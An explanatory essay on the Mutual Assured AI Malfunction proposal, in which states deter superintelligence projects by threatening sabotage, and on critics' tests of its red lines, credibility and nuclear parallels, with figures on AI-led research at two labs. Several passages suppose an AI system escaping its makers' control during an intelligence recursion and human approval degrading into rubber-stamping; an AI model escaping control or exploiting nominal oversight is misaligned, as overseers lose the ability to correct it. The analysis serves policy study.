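# How AI safety researchers would change the proposal to deter superintelligence projects by sabotage

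## The 2025 proposal and the researchers who responded

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that compete to develop advanced artificial intelligence. If it works, governments will not try to build superintelligence ahead of everyone else, because they will expect rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. The three also want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to build up their own chip industries, but most of the debate was about deterrence by sabotage.

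By superintelligence, or ASI, Hendrycks and colleagues mean AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

Hendrycks later defended the proposal with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same center, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They consider a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers, which could develop anti-missile systems, drones and cyberweapons that no one else could match. The pace matters more to them than any single weapon, because the leader would keep fielding breakthroughs faster than others could. It might even strip its rivals of their nuclear deterrent. A lead this large is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), describe it as a position that even nuclear-armed adversaries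 could not seriously resist.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. Delaney gives a reason in his later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025): international pressure normally makes governments keep their word, but it stops working on a state once that state has a decisive advantage.

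A rival also has to worry that the leading state will lose control of its own superintelligence. That would put the leading state and its allies in the same danger as its rivals.

What Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion raises both fears. This is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. A developer that reached this stage could enormously expand its research effort, so a lead of a few months, harmless at today's pace, might become overwhelming. Human oversight would also be weakest during this period.

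Wildeford and Delaney are unsure whether such a gap would open. They note that from 2022 to 2025 capabilities advanced at a manageable pace, with China only about six months behind the United States. A country that fell behind could also steal a finished model by copying its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained system. And a state might harden its nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible second strike, whatever the other side's AI can do. Delaney later added that engineers can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

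Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small gap today is poor evidence about a recursion, since a recursion would widen it. That is a fair reply to the argument from past progress, but a weaker one to the argument from nuclear forces, which would hold even if the gap became large. Both camps accept that the gap matters and that no absolute level of capability does. If China expected to stay close behind throughout, it would have little reason to fear American domination or to attack. A small gap would not ease the fear of lost control, though, because a system that escapes its makers threatens a close competitor as much as a distant one.

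### How the threat would work

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. The deterring state communicates a red line, the act that will trigger its response, and threatens a response that the other side can believe. Abecassis gives the example of Taiwan, where the implicit red line is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island and the threat is possible American military intervention and severe economic consequences.

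MAIM is meant to deter "destabilizing" AI projects, meaning those whose results could upset the balance of power. An intelligence recursion is the main example of a red line. The response is a maiming attack, which is any action that disrupts a rival's AI project. Abecassis sorts the paper's options into covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes and, at the extreme, broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's milder examples include hacking a training run and secretly hiring criminals to cut a data centre's fibre-optic cables. A severe example is setting off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent.

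The paper speaks of rival states in general. Wildeford and Delaney restate its argument with the United States in the lead and China as the would-be saboteur, and most of the later discussion follows them. In their version the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The first state to reach superintelligence can turn its lead into something close to world domination.
2. China would rather risk war than live under American domination, so it threatens to attack American AI projects.
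3. The United States would rather concede some AI development than fight China, so it slows down, probably through a negotiated agreement that binds both sides.
4. The result is a stable balance in which neither an all-out race nor a war takes place.

Each step depends on the ones before it. China has no motive to threaten anyone if it does not expect to be dominated, and the United States has no motive to slow down if it thinks China is bluffing. The argument also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Delaney concedes that this is a poor fit for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions about AI, though he expects Washington to take a more active role once the attacks begin.

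Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM to nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD), and the comparison has caused some trouble. MAD deters a state from launching its missiles by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption, since the sabotage comes before the dangerous system exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and call the parallel with MAD a teaching device. MAIM requires only that each side be able to sabotage the other's projects with whatever tools it has, which need not include AI.

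Hendrycks and Khoja argue that superintelligence projects would be open to sabotage because frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. They also consider security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax, and think the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years.

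The authors of the proposal do not think that mutual fear would produce a stable arrangement unaided, and much of what they recommend aims to make the threat safer to live with:

- States should set out an escalation ladder, an ordered series of responses from mild to severe, so that the target of an early attack can back down before a worse one.
- They should build data centres far from cities. An attack would then kill fewer people and would be less likely to start a war.
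- They should avoid hardening their AI facilities against sabotage in ways that a rival could read as a drastic escalation.
- They should talk to each other about which projects they would consider intolerable, and revise those red lines as the technology changes.
- They should accept transparency measures, among them checks on where AI chips are and inspections of data centres with the help of AI.

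The third item is the strangest, because it would have a government deliberately leave some of its most valuable infrastructure exposed. But it follows from the proposal's logic, since the threat of sabotage can't deter a state whose project is immune to it.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. None of MAIM's other proponents describes it as permanent either.

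### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM can be read as a descriptive or a normative claim. The descriptive claim is that states will threaten or carry out sabotage, and that this will keep any state from building superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that states should try to bring about such a regime and make it more stable, because it is the safest realistic option.

Readers had difficulty telling which of the two its authors meant. Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear and assessed only the forecast. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their essay, admitted that the paper could have been clearer and separated the two claims. For the descriptive claim, the commenter cited features of AI development that are "fortunate" for now. Large projects need vast concentrations of computing power, so rival states can watch and cripple them, and those states have good reason to do so when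 they see a large gap opening or a serious risk of lost control.

These features may not last. Training might come to need less concentrated hardware, and governments might make their projects harder to spy on. The commenter's normative claim is that states that prefer a stable balance should therefore work to keep their projects mutually vulnerable, for instance by agreeing to keep their computing power in a few known places. A state could enforce some of this alone, say by threatening to attack any large underground data centre that a rival begins to build, but other parts need consent. The commenter also granted that a state bent on escaping the regime would have attractive ways to try, including threatening all-out retaliation against anyone who sabotaged it.

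Delaney later concluded that the paper had defended both claims and that several of the responses had mixed them up. His analysis of the normative claim shows how much it depends on judgment. He compares three outcomes: a nuclear war over AI, a long joint slowdown agreed between the United States and China, and a race in which the United States pushes ahead alone while China holds back. He values the slowdown by taking the chance of solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) with the extra time and multiplying it by the worth of a future shared with China. For the race, he multiplies the chance of solving alignment without that time by the worth of a future under American dominance. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a major pause might accept even some missile strikes to get one, while someone who gives more weight to nuclear winter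 would not.

The distinction also matters for the main defence of the proposal. Several critics warned that sabotage could escalate into war. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that MAIM's escalation ladders and inspections reduce it. Their reply succeeds only if the forecast is roughly right. If states are going to attack each other's projects anyway, it is better that they follow rules they all understand. But if they would otherwise have left those projects alone, a policy of preparing and announcing attacks creates a new danger.

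### Who responded, and when

The idea that states might have to stop AI projects by force predates MAIM. Abecassis traces it to a 2023 article in *TIME* in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that countries that signed it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Yudkowsky wanted force to back an agreement, while Hendrycks and his co-authors start with force and hope it will lead to one.

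The first responses to their paper came in March 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Commenters objected that nobody knows how much computing power a system needs to begin improving itself, so nobody knows when to sound the alarm. In a long commentary, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz also separated the claim that MAIM is the default from the claim that states should pursue it. He doubted that governments would recognize when to act, or act if they did.

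Wildeford, a forecaster and policy analyst, and Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, responded to the paper within about a month, in an essay published on Wildeford's newsletter by 6 April 2025. They compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence point by point and find it weaker on most points. Some of their comparison draws on earlier work by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts who also study competition over AI.

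On 11 April, Abecassis published his essay with MIRI, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, in a series where authors speak for themselves and not for the institute. He tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence and concludes that its main weakness is the red lines. In May, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team described four scenarios for how governments might handle advanced AI, one of which involves mutual threats of sabotage.

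Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics on 22 September 2025. Delaney, who had earlier argued one side, published a review on 9 December that collected the strongest reasons on both.

Most of these writers think Hendrycks and his co-authors identified a real problem. Abecassis credits them with seeing that states will act if a rival develops AI without restraint. Mowshowitz calls the plan far from crazy if its assumptions hold, and Wildeford and Delaney consider it a useful starting point that needs significant refinement. Their proposed changes differ considerably. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that policymakers may need frameworks designed for AI rather than borrowed from the nuclear age, while Abecassis would keep the threat but apply it to an earlier stage, such as the making of advanced chips.

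## Seven conditions a deterrent threat must meet

Abecassis wanted a test that would apply to any deterrent threat, whether it concerned an invasion or a data centre. He took part of it from *Understanding Deterrence*, a 2018 survey by Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces. Osinga and Sweijs (2021) reprinted the survey with slight revisions in *Deterrence in the 21st Century*.

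Mazarr reduces a very large literature to three conditions for success. The potential aggressor's motive must not be overwhelming. The defender must make clear what it wants to prevent and how it will respond. And the aggressor must believe that the defender has the capability and the will to carry out its threat. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis splits these up and adds to them, which gives seven:

1. The deterred party cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
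2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The deterrer's capability is credible.
5. The deterrer's will is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the deterred party could gain.
7. The deterred party responds to costs and benefits.

Conditions 1 to 3 concern the red line, 4 and 5 concern the credibility of the threat, and 6 and 7 concern the deterred party's calculation. Condition 7 requires only that leaders consider consequences when they decide, not that they be perfectly rational.

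The conditions on clarity, capability and will are almost unchanged from Mazarr. Condition 6 restates his point about motive, because a state that wants something badly will accept more harm to get it. But none of his three conditions corresponds to condition 1 or 2. Mazarr writes mainly about armed attack, where an army cannot conquer a country without crossing its border and seldom crosses it unseen. An AI project might reach superintelligence without crossing the line that a threat sets, or might cross it unseen.

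### The conditions applied to Taiwan

Abecassis's example of Taiwan is useful for working through all seven conditions because it involves neither AI nor, initially, nuclear weapons.

China cannot invade Taiwan without starting a large-scale attack, so the red line and the unwanted action are the same event. But Beijing could instead harass ships or occupy a minor island, and no single step would look like grounds for war. Abecassis names Taiwan as one of the places where this tactic, known as salami slicing, is already a problem for deterrence. According to Mazarr, a defender cannot respond to every small violation, but its position gradually weakens if it never responds. Monitoring is easier, at least for a full invasion, because a fleet large enough to carry an army across the strait is hard to hide.

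The American policy of "strategic ambiguity" only partly meets the condition of clear communication. Beijing can be fairly sure which act is at issue, but much less sure how Washington would respond. Mazarr considers this kind of vagueness dangerous. The United States declined to state its threat plainly before North Korea invaded the South in 1950 and before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and both aggressors persuaded themselves that they could seize their target without a decisive American response. He also explains that governments stay vague because an explicit threat commits them to expensive preparations and may antagonize a rival that never intended to attack.

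As for capability, American forces would have to fight thousands of miles from home. Mazarr thinks enough local force to rule out a quick, easy victory can deter an attacker, even if the defender isn't certain to win. This worked in Western Europe during the Cold War, when Soviet armies outnumbered NATO's.

Will is harder to establish, because the United States would be defending Taiwan rather than itself. Strategists call this extended deterrence, and they spent much of the Cold War arguing about whether an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris. MAIM has an advantage here, because a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project is protecting itself, and Mazarr observes that an aggressor can almost always expect a state to fight in its own defence. This advantage is only partial, because a training run in another country does not look like an attack,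 and a government must be convinced of the danger before it will act as if its survival were at stake.

The last two conditions depend on how Beijing weighs the harm from war and sanctions against the gain from holding Taiwan, and against the harm from leaving things as they are. Mazarr stresses the second comparison. Japan attacked a stronger United States in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was national ruin, and they persuaded themselves that they could win. In Mazarr's account, such desperation motivates aggression as often as opportunism does.

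### MAIM against the same list

Taiwan comes out best on having a red line that China cannot avoid and the United States can observe. MAIM comes out worst there.

| Condition | Abecassis's verdict on MAIM |
|---|---|
| 1. Unavoidable red line | Not met: the proposed line comes too late, and developers can approach it gradually |
| 2. Observable red line | Not met: even developers cannot reliably predict their systems' abilities, and foreign governments know less |
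| 3. Clear red line | Not met: the paper does not define "destabilizing" projects precisely |
| 4. Credible capability | Questionable: sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| 5. Credible will | Uncertain: open attacks carry serious risks, though an escalation ladder might help a state show resolve |
| 6. Sufficient cost | Probably not met by sabotage alone |
| 7. Responsiveness | Uncertain: leaders might fear a failed gamble, or fear a rival's success more |

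Abecassis would fix the red lines first. That order makes sense because even a state with excellent means of sabotage has to know when to use them, and its rival has to know what to avoid.

The list leaves out reassurance. Mazarr argues that threats work best when the defender also offers it, and he cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that the threatened pain must appear to depend on what the other side does. If a state expects to suffer whether or not it holds back, it has no reason to hold back. Under MAIM, a government that stopped short of the red line would want some assurance that its rival would neither sabotage it nor use the pause to build superintelligence itself. Abecassis mentions inducements and assurances, including a share in the benefits of AI, as a subject for further research, but his conditions don't include them. A proposal could therefore meet all seven and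 still fail because nobody believed that restraint would be rewarded.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The Center for AI Safety, which supports MAIM, wrote in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* that the dynamic "mirrors" mutual assured destruction (MAD). Wildeford and Delaney begin by testing that comparison. They list seven features that they think make MAD work, and find four absent from MAIM and three doubtful.

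| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM |
|---|---|
| A launch is a clear red line | Absent: no step in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear strike |
| The victim sees the attack coming | Absent: a state might conceal a project, and rivals might misjudge even a visible one |
| The victim knows who attacked | Absent: an AI-run attack could imitate another country's methods |
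| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Doubtful: nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable |
| Retaliation succeeds | Doubtful: maiming attacks are untried, and developers can rebuild or relocate |
| Weapons stay under their owners' control | Doubtful: an advanced AI system might escape |
| Both sides understand the dynamic | Absent: governments do not yet act on MAIM's principles |

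In the nuclear case these features all support one expectation, that whoever strikes first will suffer a devastating strike in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives a compact version of the reasoning. Suppose a state is considering a first strike. Let V be the value of disarming its enemy, π the probability that the strike succeeds, D the destruction the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the outlay for the attempt. The attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than

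(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, any prize worth more than about 12 justifies it. If the enemy can protect enough of its missiles to cut that chance to 10%, the prize has to be worth more than 910. So when the enemy has a secure second strike, almost no first strike is worth the risk.

This restraint is missing from the paper's model of the AGI race. If the leader succeeds, it dominates the other side so completely that no credible second strike remains, and if it loses control of its system, both sides are ruined.

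### Pre-emption and retaliation

Hendrycks and Khoja instead conclude from the absence of a second strike that rivals have to act before a state has superintelligence, because nobody could retaliate against it afterwards. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay had made a similar point in defence of MAIM, complaining that parts of the comparison treated MAIM as an exchange of attacks by AI systems.

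Hendrycks and Khoja turned this into a general reply. MAIM works by pre-emption, so it does not depend on retaliation. It also does not depend on attribution, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a developer who would never learn who was responsible. They concluded that Wildeford and Delaney judged MAIM by the standards of the wrong kind of deterrence. Khoja thought their essay perhaps argued for AI deterrence better than the original paper.

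The reply removes the need for two of the seven features. The saboteur does not need a surviving second strike, because it moves first, with its forces intact. But the fear of retaliation, which under MAD restrains the state that might break the peace, under MAIM restrains the state that is supposed to enforce the red line. China would have to consider how the United States might respond to an attack on an American data centre. Wildeford and Delaney raise this as a separate objection, and it makes China's will to act less credible.

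The attribution condition also mostly does not apply. Wildeford and Delaney's examples, such as an autonomous swarm with no clear operator, are attacks carried out by AI, which MAIM was never meant to deter. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line and that worse may follow. A government cannot take a severed cable as a warning if it thinks the damage was accidental, or blames the wrong country. A saboteur that wants to send a warning therefore has to let its target know, even if only privately, who was responsible and why.

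The attack must still succeed, and the commenter who defended MAIM granted that whether it would is a valid question. The formula for a nuclear first strike shows why success matters so much. Let π now be the chance that a superintelligence project survives sabotage, V the value of finishing it, and I the cost of the project. If the developer loses nothing beyond the project, D is zero and the formula reduces to I/π. A government that values superintelligence at a hundred times the cost of building it would then go ahead unless sabotage cut its chances below 1 in 100. A cautious government would give up sooner, but the threat still deters it only by lowering the project's expected chance of survival. MAD can tolerate more doubt about a single strike because the penalty for failure is so large.

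Clear red lines and visibility also remain necessary, and pre-emption makes these conditions harder to meet. A state that plans to retaliate can wait for an event such as a missile launch, but one that plans to pre-empt has to decide that a danger is imminent while the other side can still say it is doing ordinary research. Wildeford and Delaney had already considered the pre-emptive side of nuclear policy in a footnote. They write that for countries the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize as nuclear powers, building a weapon is itself the red line, and that this line is also fairly clear and visible, unlike some possible forms of AI development.

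Iran belongs to this group, so the objection also applies to the comparison that Hendrycks and Khoja prefer. The comparison is also awkward because it shows that states will disrupt a programme they fear, but is weaker evidence that the prospect of disruption keeps a government from starting one. Iran had a programme to disrupt, and a deterring state resorts to pre-emption after its threat has failed.

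Mutual understanding is missing now but may develop with time. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAD would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930. They also expect intelligence agencies to spy on rival AI projects, and cyber commands to prepare attacks on them, whether or not anyone has heard of MAIM. They may well be right about these preparations, but deterrence also requires the other government to know about them and to understand what would trigger an attack.

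The remaining feature, secure control over the weapon, gives little reason to object to MAIM. It matters for nuclear weapons because states keep thousands of them. Under MAIM, no state is meant to have superintelligence, and the danger that a superintelligence might escape gives rivals another reason to intervene, which makes their threat more believable.

### Why the reply leaves Abecassis's test standing

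All four features that survive the reply have counterparts in Abecassis's list. A clear red line matches his conditions 1 and 3, visibility matches condition 2, the success of the attack corresponds to capability, and mutual understanding corresponds largely to communication. Without the retaliatory parts, the two critiques are much the same. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because both draw on Mazarr's work. Abecassis used his survey, and Wildeford and Delaney used an essay on AI competition that he had written with two colleagues.

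Abecassis asks whether a state can detect a forbidden act and make a believable threat against it, and a pre-emptive threat has to meet those requirements like any other. He does not require a second strike or an identifiable attacker. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, a general introduction to deterrence, likewise says the adversary must perceive both capability and will, and does not tie either to nuclear weapons.

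Mazarr's distinction between denial and punishment helps show which parts of MAIM the pre-emption reply covers. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a defender places enough troops in an invader's path. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond that failure, such as sanctions or nuclear escalation. MAD relies on punishment, whereas sabotage of an AI project is denial, and Abecassis analyses it as such. He doubts, however, that denial alone would hurt a determined state enough, and expects that MAIM would have to resort to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The original paper's escalation ladder already includes such threats. On those upper rungs, MAIM becomes a policy of punishment, and the questions about retaliation that Hendrycks and Khoja set aside apply again.

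They answer Abecassis on other grounds, disputing how fast an intelligence recursion would run and arguing that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state. They also write that MAD has succeeded even though reality has strained its assumptions in several ways. If they are right, a proposal that fails some of Abecassis's conditions might still work.

The historical record gives some support to the view that a deterrent threat can sometimes work despite a single weakness. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for the US Army, examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries. Deterrence succeeded in some cases where the aggressor was highly motivated, in some where the American commitment was limited or ambiguous, and in some where the local balance of forces favoured the aggressor.

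Ambiguous threats have worked, but in every failure that Mazarr and colleagues found, the United States had been less than entirely clear about its interests and intentions. They rank clarity second only to the aggressor's motive. These findings are in tension with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that deterrence does not need precise red lines announced in advance. The study also covers only large-scale conventional attacks. It leaves out "gray-zone" campaigns, in which a state advances by steps too small to justify a war, and gradual progress towards automated AI research resembles these campaigns more than an invasion.

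## Where to draw the red line

The red line that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most often offer for MAIM is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks gave this example in a post on X, quoted in Abecassis's MIRI essay, and wrote that such a recursion would probably take months and that rivals would be able to notice and disrupt it.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why a recursion, in which AI systems do AI research, would alarm a rival. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. In theory, the copies do the work of a million researchers. The real gain might be far smaller, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. They also expect that anyone who started a recursion at full speed with present safeguards would probably lose control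 of it.

The line suits governments that want to keep developing AI, because it forbids one use of the technology and permits most others. A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, stressed that a recursion is an application of AI. Companies could keep selling chatbots and coding tools, and their own researchers could keep using them. Only a developer that handed the research itself over to AI would cross the line. The paper also distinguishes a recursion from research in which AI assists, so the line works only if a foreign government can tell when AI has gone from assisting with the research to doing it.

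### Five objections

Abecassis doubts that it can. His first objection is that a government that waits until its rival is running automated researchers is responding "as late in the game as one could possibly react". The line permits autonomous software development but is supposed to prevent a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. If a developer can get from autonomous software development to such an advantage quickly, its rivals have almost no margin for error.

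Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, discuss the same problem in terms of breakout time, which is how long a state needs to advance secretly from permitted AI activity to a dangerous capability. Rivals have to detect the breakout and respond before it is complete. As a formula:

time to detect + time to decide + time to disrupt < breakout time

Suppose a recursion takes six months to produce a decisive advantage. If a rival's intelligence agencies need three months to be confident of what they are seeing, and its leaders need two more to agree on a response, one month is left for sabotage. If the recursion takes six weeks, it will be over before the agencies are confident.

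Abecassis also objects that progress towards the line is gradual. AI systems already speed up the work of the people who build them, and he expects this effect to grow smoothly. A state could therefore approach the line in steps too small to provoke a response, a tactic known as salami slicing. Delaney describes how the United States could do this by slowly adding computing capacity and enlarging its training runs, so that China never sees a sudden change that would prompt it to intervene.

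One remedy would be to draw the line earlier, at building systems capable of automated AI research rather than at running them. Abecassis finds that this raises three more problems. The first is that capabilities advance broadly, so a company that wants to make the best programming model will probably also make it better at AI research, even without trying to. A line that caught such models would therefore restrict a great deal of ordinary development, which the proposal was meant to leave alone.

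Capabilities are also hard to predict. Abecassis notes that developers have been unable to forecast how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, a much narrower question than whether it could run a research programme. A foreign government would have to forecast this from a distance, partly by interpreting the opinions of engineers it was spying on.

A model's abilities can grow after its main training is over. Developers can train it further on particular tasks, or give it scaffolding, software that lets it use tools and carry out long series of steps. A model that was safely below the line when inspectors tested it could end up above it. Barnett and Scher point out that a rival might find it fairly easy to disrupt a large initial training run, but could have very little warning of a small amount of extra training on an existing model.

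The objection about timing relies on a forecast of fast recursion and is weaker if recursion turns out to be slow. The objection about gradual progress doesn't depend on speed in the same way. The last three objections apply mainly to a line based on capabilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors can avoid them by drawing the line only at the use of AI to run research, but that returns them to the latest possible line.

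### What happened in 2026

In April 2025, Abecassis was writing about the future. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research is now done by AI.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. Three months earlier, Anthropic had written in *When AI builds itself* that a gap remained between current AI and a system that could design its own successor. It compared the work it gives Claude to the stages of a career. New employees carry out tasks that others specify, experienced ones work out how to reach a given goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

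The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had described three possible futures: a stall, large gains in efficiency with people still setting the direction, and full recursive self-improvement. The company placed itself in the second, and said that human review of code was its new bottleneck.

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents produce is high-level planning. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have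 taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

A rival government looking for the moment when either company crossed the line could have chosen any of several dates.

| 2026 | What the company reported | Why a rival might object | What the company could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code | AI now does most of the building | Writing code is only part of research |
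| June onwards | AI agents' total running time in OpenAI's research organisation overtook human working time | Machines supply most of the labour | People direct the machines |
| August | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | AI leads a quarter of the work | People supervise all of it |
| September | OpenAI had an automated research intern | The company uses the word "automated" itself | An intern does not set the agenda |

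On a literal reading, neither company crossed the line at any of these points, because none of this research was fully automated. But a government that used this reading could not act until people had given up the last important decisions. To act sooner, it would have to say what share of the work was too much, and the figures give no reason to consider 26% more dangerous than 20% or 40%. The share also rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is fast enough that it could double again while two governments were still arguing about what "led" means.

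The number of agents would not have shown whether a recursion was under way either. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This differs from a recursion mostly because humans direct the work, which is difficult to observe from abroad. A laboratory where people choose the plans would use the same electricity and chips as one where people approve whatever plans the machines propose.

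Approval can also become a formality. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a "human in the loop" in a military command system might end up reflexively clicking "accept, accept, accept". The same could happen in a research laboratory, and its government could still truthfully say that a person had approved every step.

All these figures come from the laboratories. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.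 It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The same criticism applies to a red line at full automation, since a state could gain much of the advantage its rivals fear without reaching that line.

A rival would at least have had some warning without needing spies. OpenAI had published a target date for its automated researcher. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's chief scientist had described the growing dangers of faster AI progress and called for companies to slow down. But the companies published this information when nobody was threatening to attack a laboratory for reporting too high a number. Under such a threat, they would have a strong reason to publish less or to count differently.

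The events of 2026 also offer a partial test of a line based on capabilities. Barnett and Scher suggest that one possible line is training a model with some advanced level of ability in cyberattacks, which is also one of three "critical capabilities" that Hendrycks and his co-authors single out. On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, its newest model, might have reached the level of this ability that the company's own safety rules call critical. That is much easier to date than a rising share of research. But the model already existed when the evidence arrived, so a rival would have been too late to prevent its training. OpenAI had also defined the threshold and tested for it itself.

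### Chips and data centres

Abecassis would draw the line at something a developer needs before it can train an advanced system, and suggests the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. He gives no figures, though MIRI's treaty proposals do. The advantage is that chip factories and very large data centres are physical objects that take a long time to build, and a government can count them without judging what the software inside them can do.

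Hendrycks and his co-authors make much of the case for this themselves. They report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to make a model and its performance on standard tests, and they want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. But they make this argument in the part about terrorists and small rogue states, while Abecassis would in effect apply it to the great powers.

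OpenAI's experience in August 2026 also somewhat supports a line based on inputs. After it restricted work on Astra, the share of its chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Its researchers moved to other models, and the extra chip use there offset about 85% of the reduction. If a company responds this way to its own safety rules, it might well respond the same way to a foreign threat against one kind of research. A limit on total computing power would be harder to get around.

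Such a limit would not end salami slicing. Delaney's example of it is about computing capacity, and a state could keep adding chips until it was just short of any threshold. But because the limit would be a number, both sides would know what counted as crossing it.

The number would have to change, however. A commenter on Delaney's review estimates that improvements in algorithms cut the cost of training a model of given ability by a factor of about three every year. After *t* years, a run that once cost C would cost

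C / 3ᵗ

A billion-dollar training run would therefore cost about $4 million after five years. By then, a threshold that catches every dangerous project today would miss most of them unless governments kept lowering it. But lowering it would restrict computers that many more companies and universities own.

Barnett and Scher go further and suggest that states could dismantle existing data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. This would lengthen breakout times, because a state that wanted to cheat would first have to rebuild. But they acknowledge that this might not be enough, because a state that already has AI systems that can automate AI research might break out quickly with quite limited computing power. Governments might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and it would be difficult to prove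 that nobody had kept a copy. The figures from 2026 make this problem more pressing than it was when Barnett and Scher wrote, since every improvement in automated research makes a limit on chips alone less effective.

They also raise a more modest idea, in a list of questions for further research, that states could agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Rivals would have time to respond if a state crossed this red line. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so rivals would have years to notice the excavation and object. The ban would also sacrifice very few benefits, since ordinary businesses have little need for data centres in such places. Hendrycks and his co-authors want formal understandings against hardened facilities too, so both camps could support it. But the ban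 would only keep projects exposed to sabotage, and states would still need another red line to decide when an exposed project had become dangerous enough to attack.

The stricter limits would hold back much more useful work. A limit on chips would also restrict medical research and customer service, which can run on the same chips as a recursion. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. He describes it as a shift from deterrence during advanced AI development to deterrence that forestalls such development altogether.

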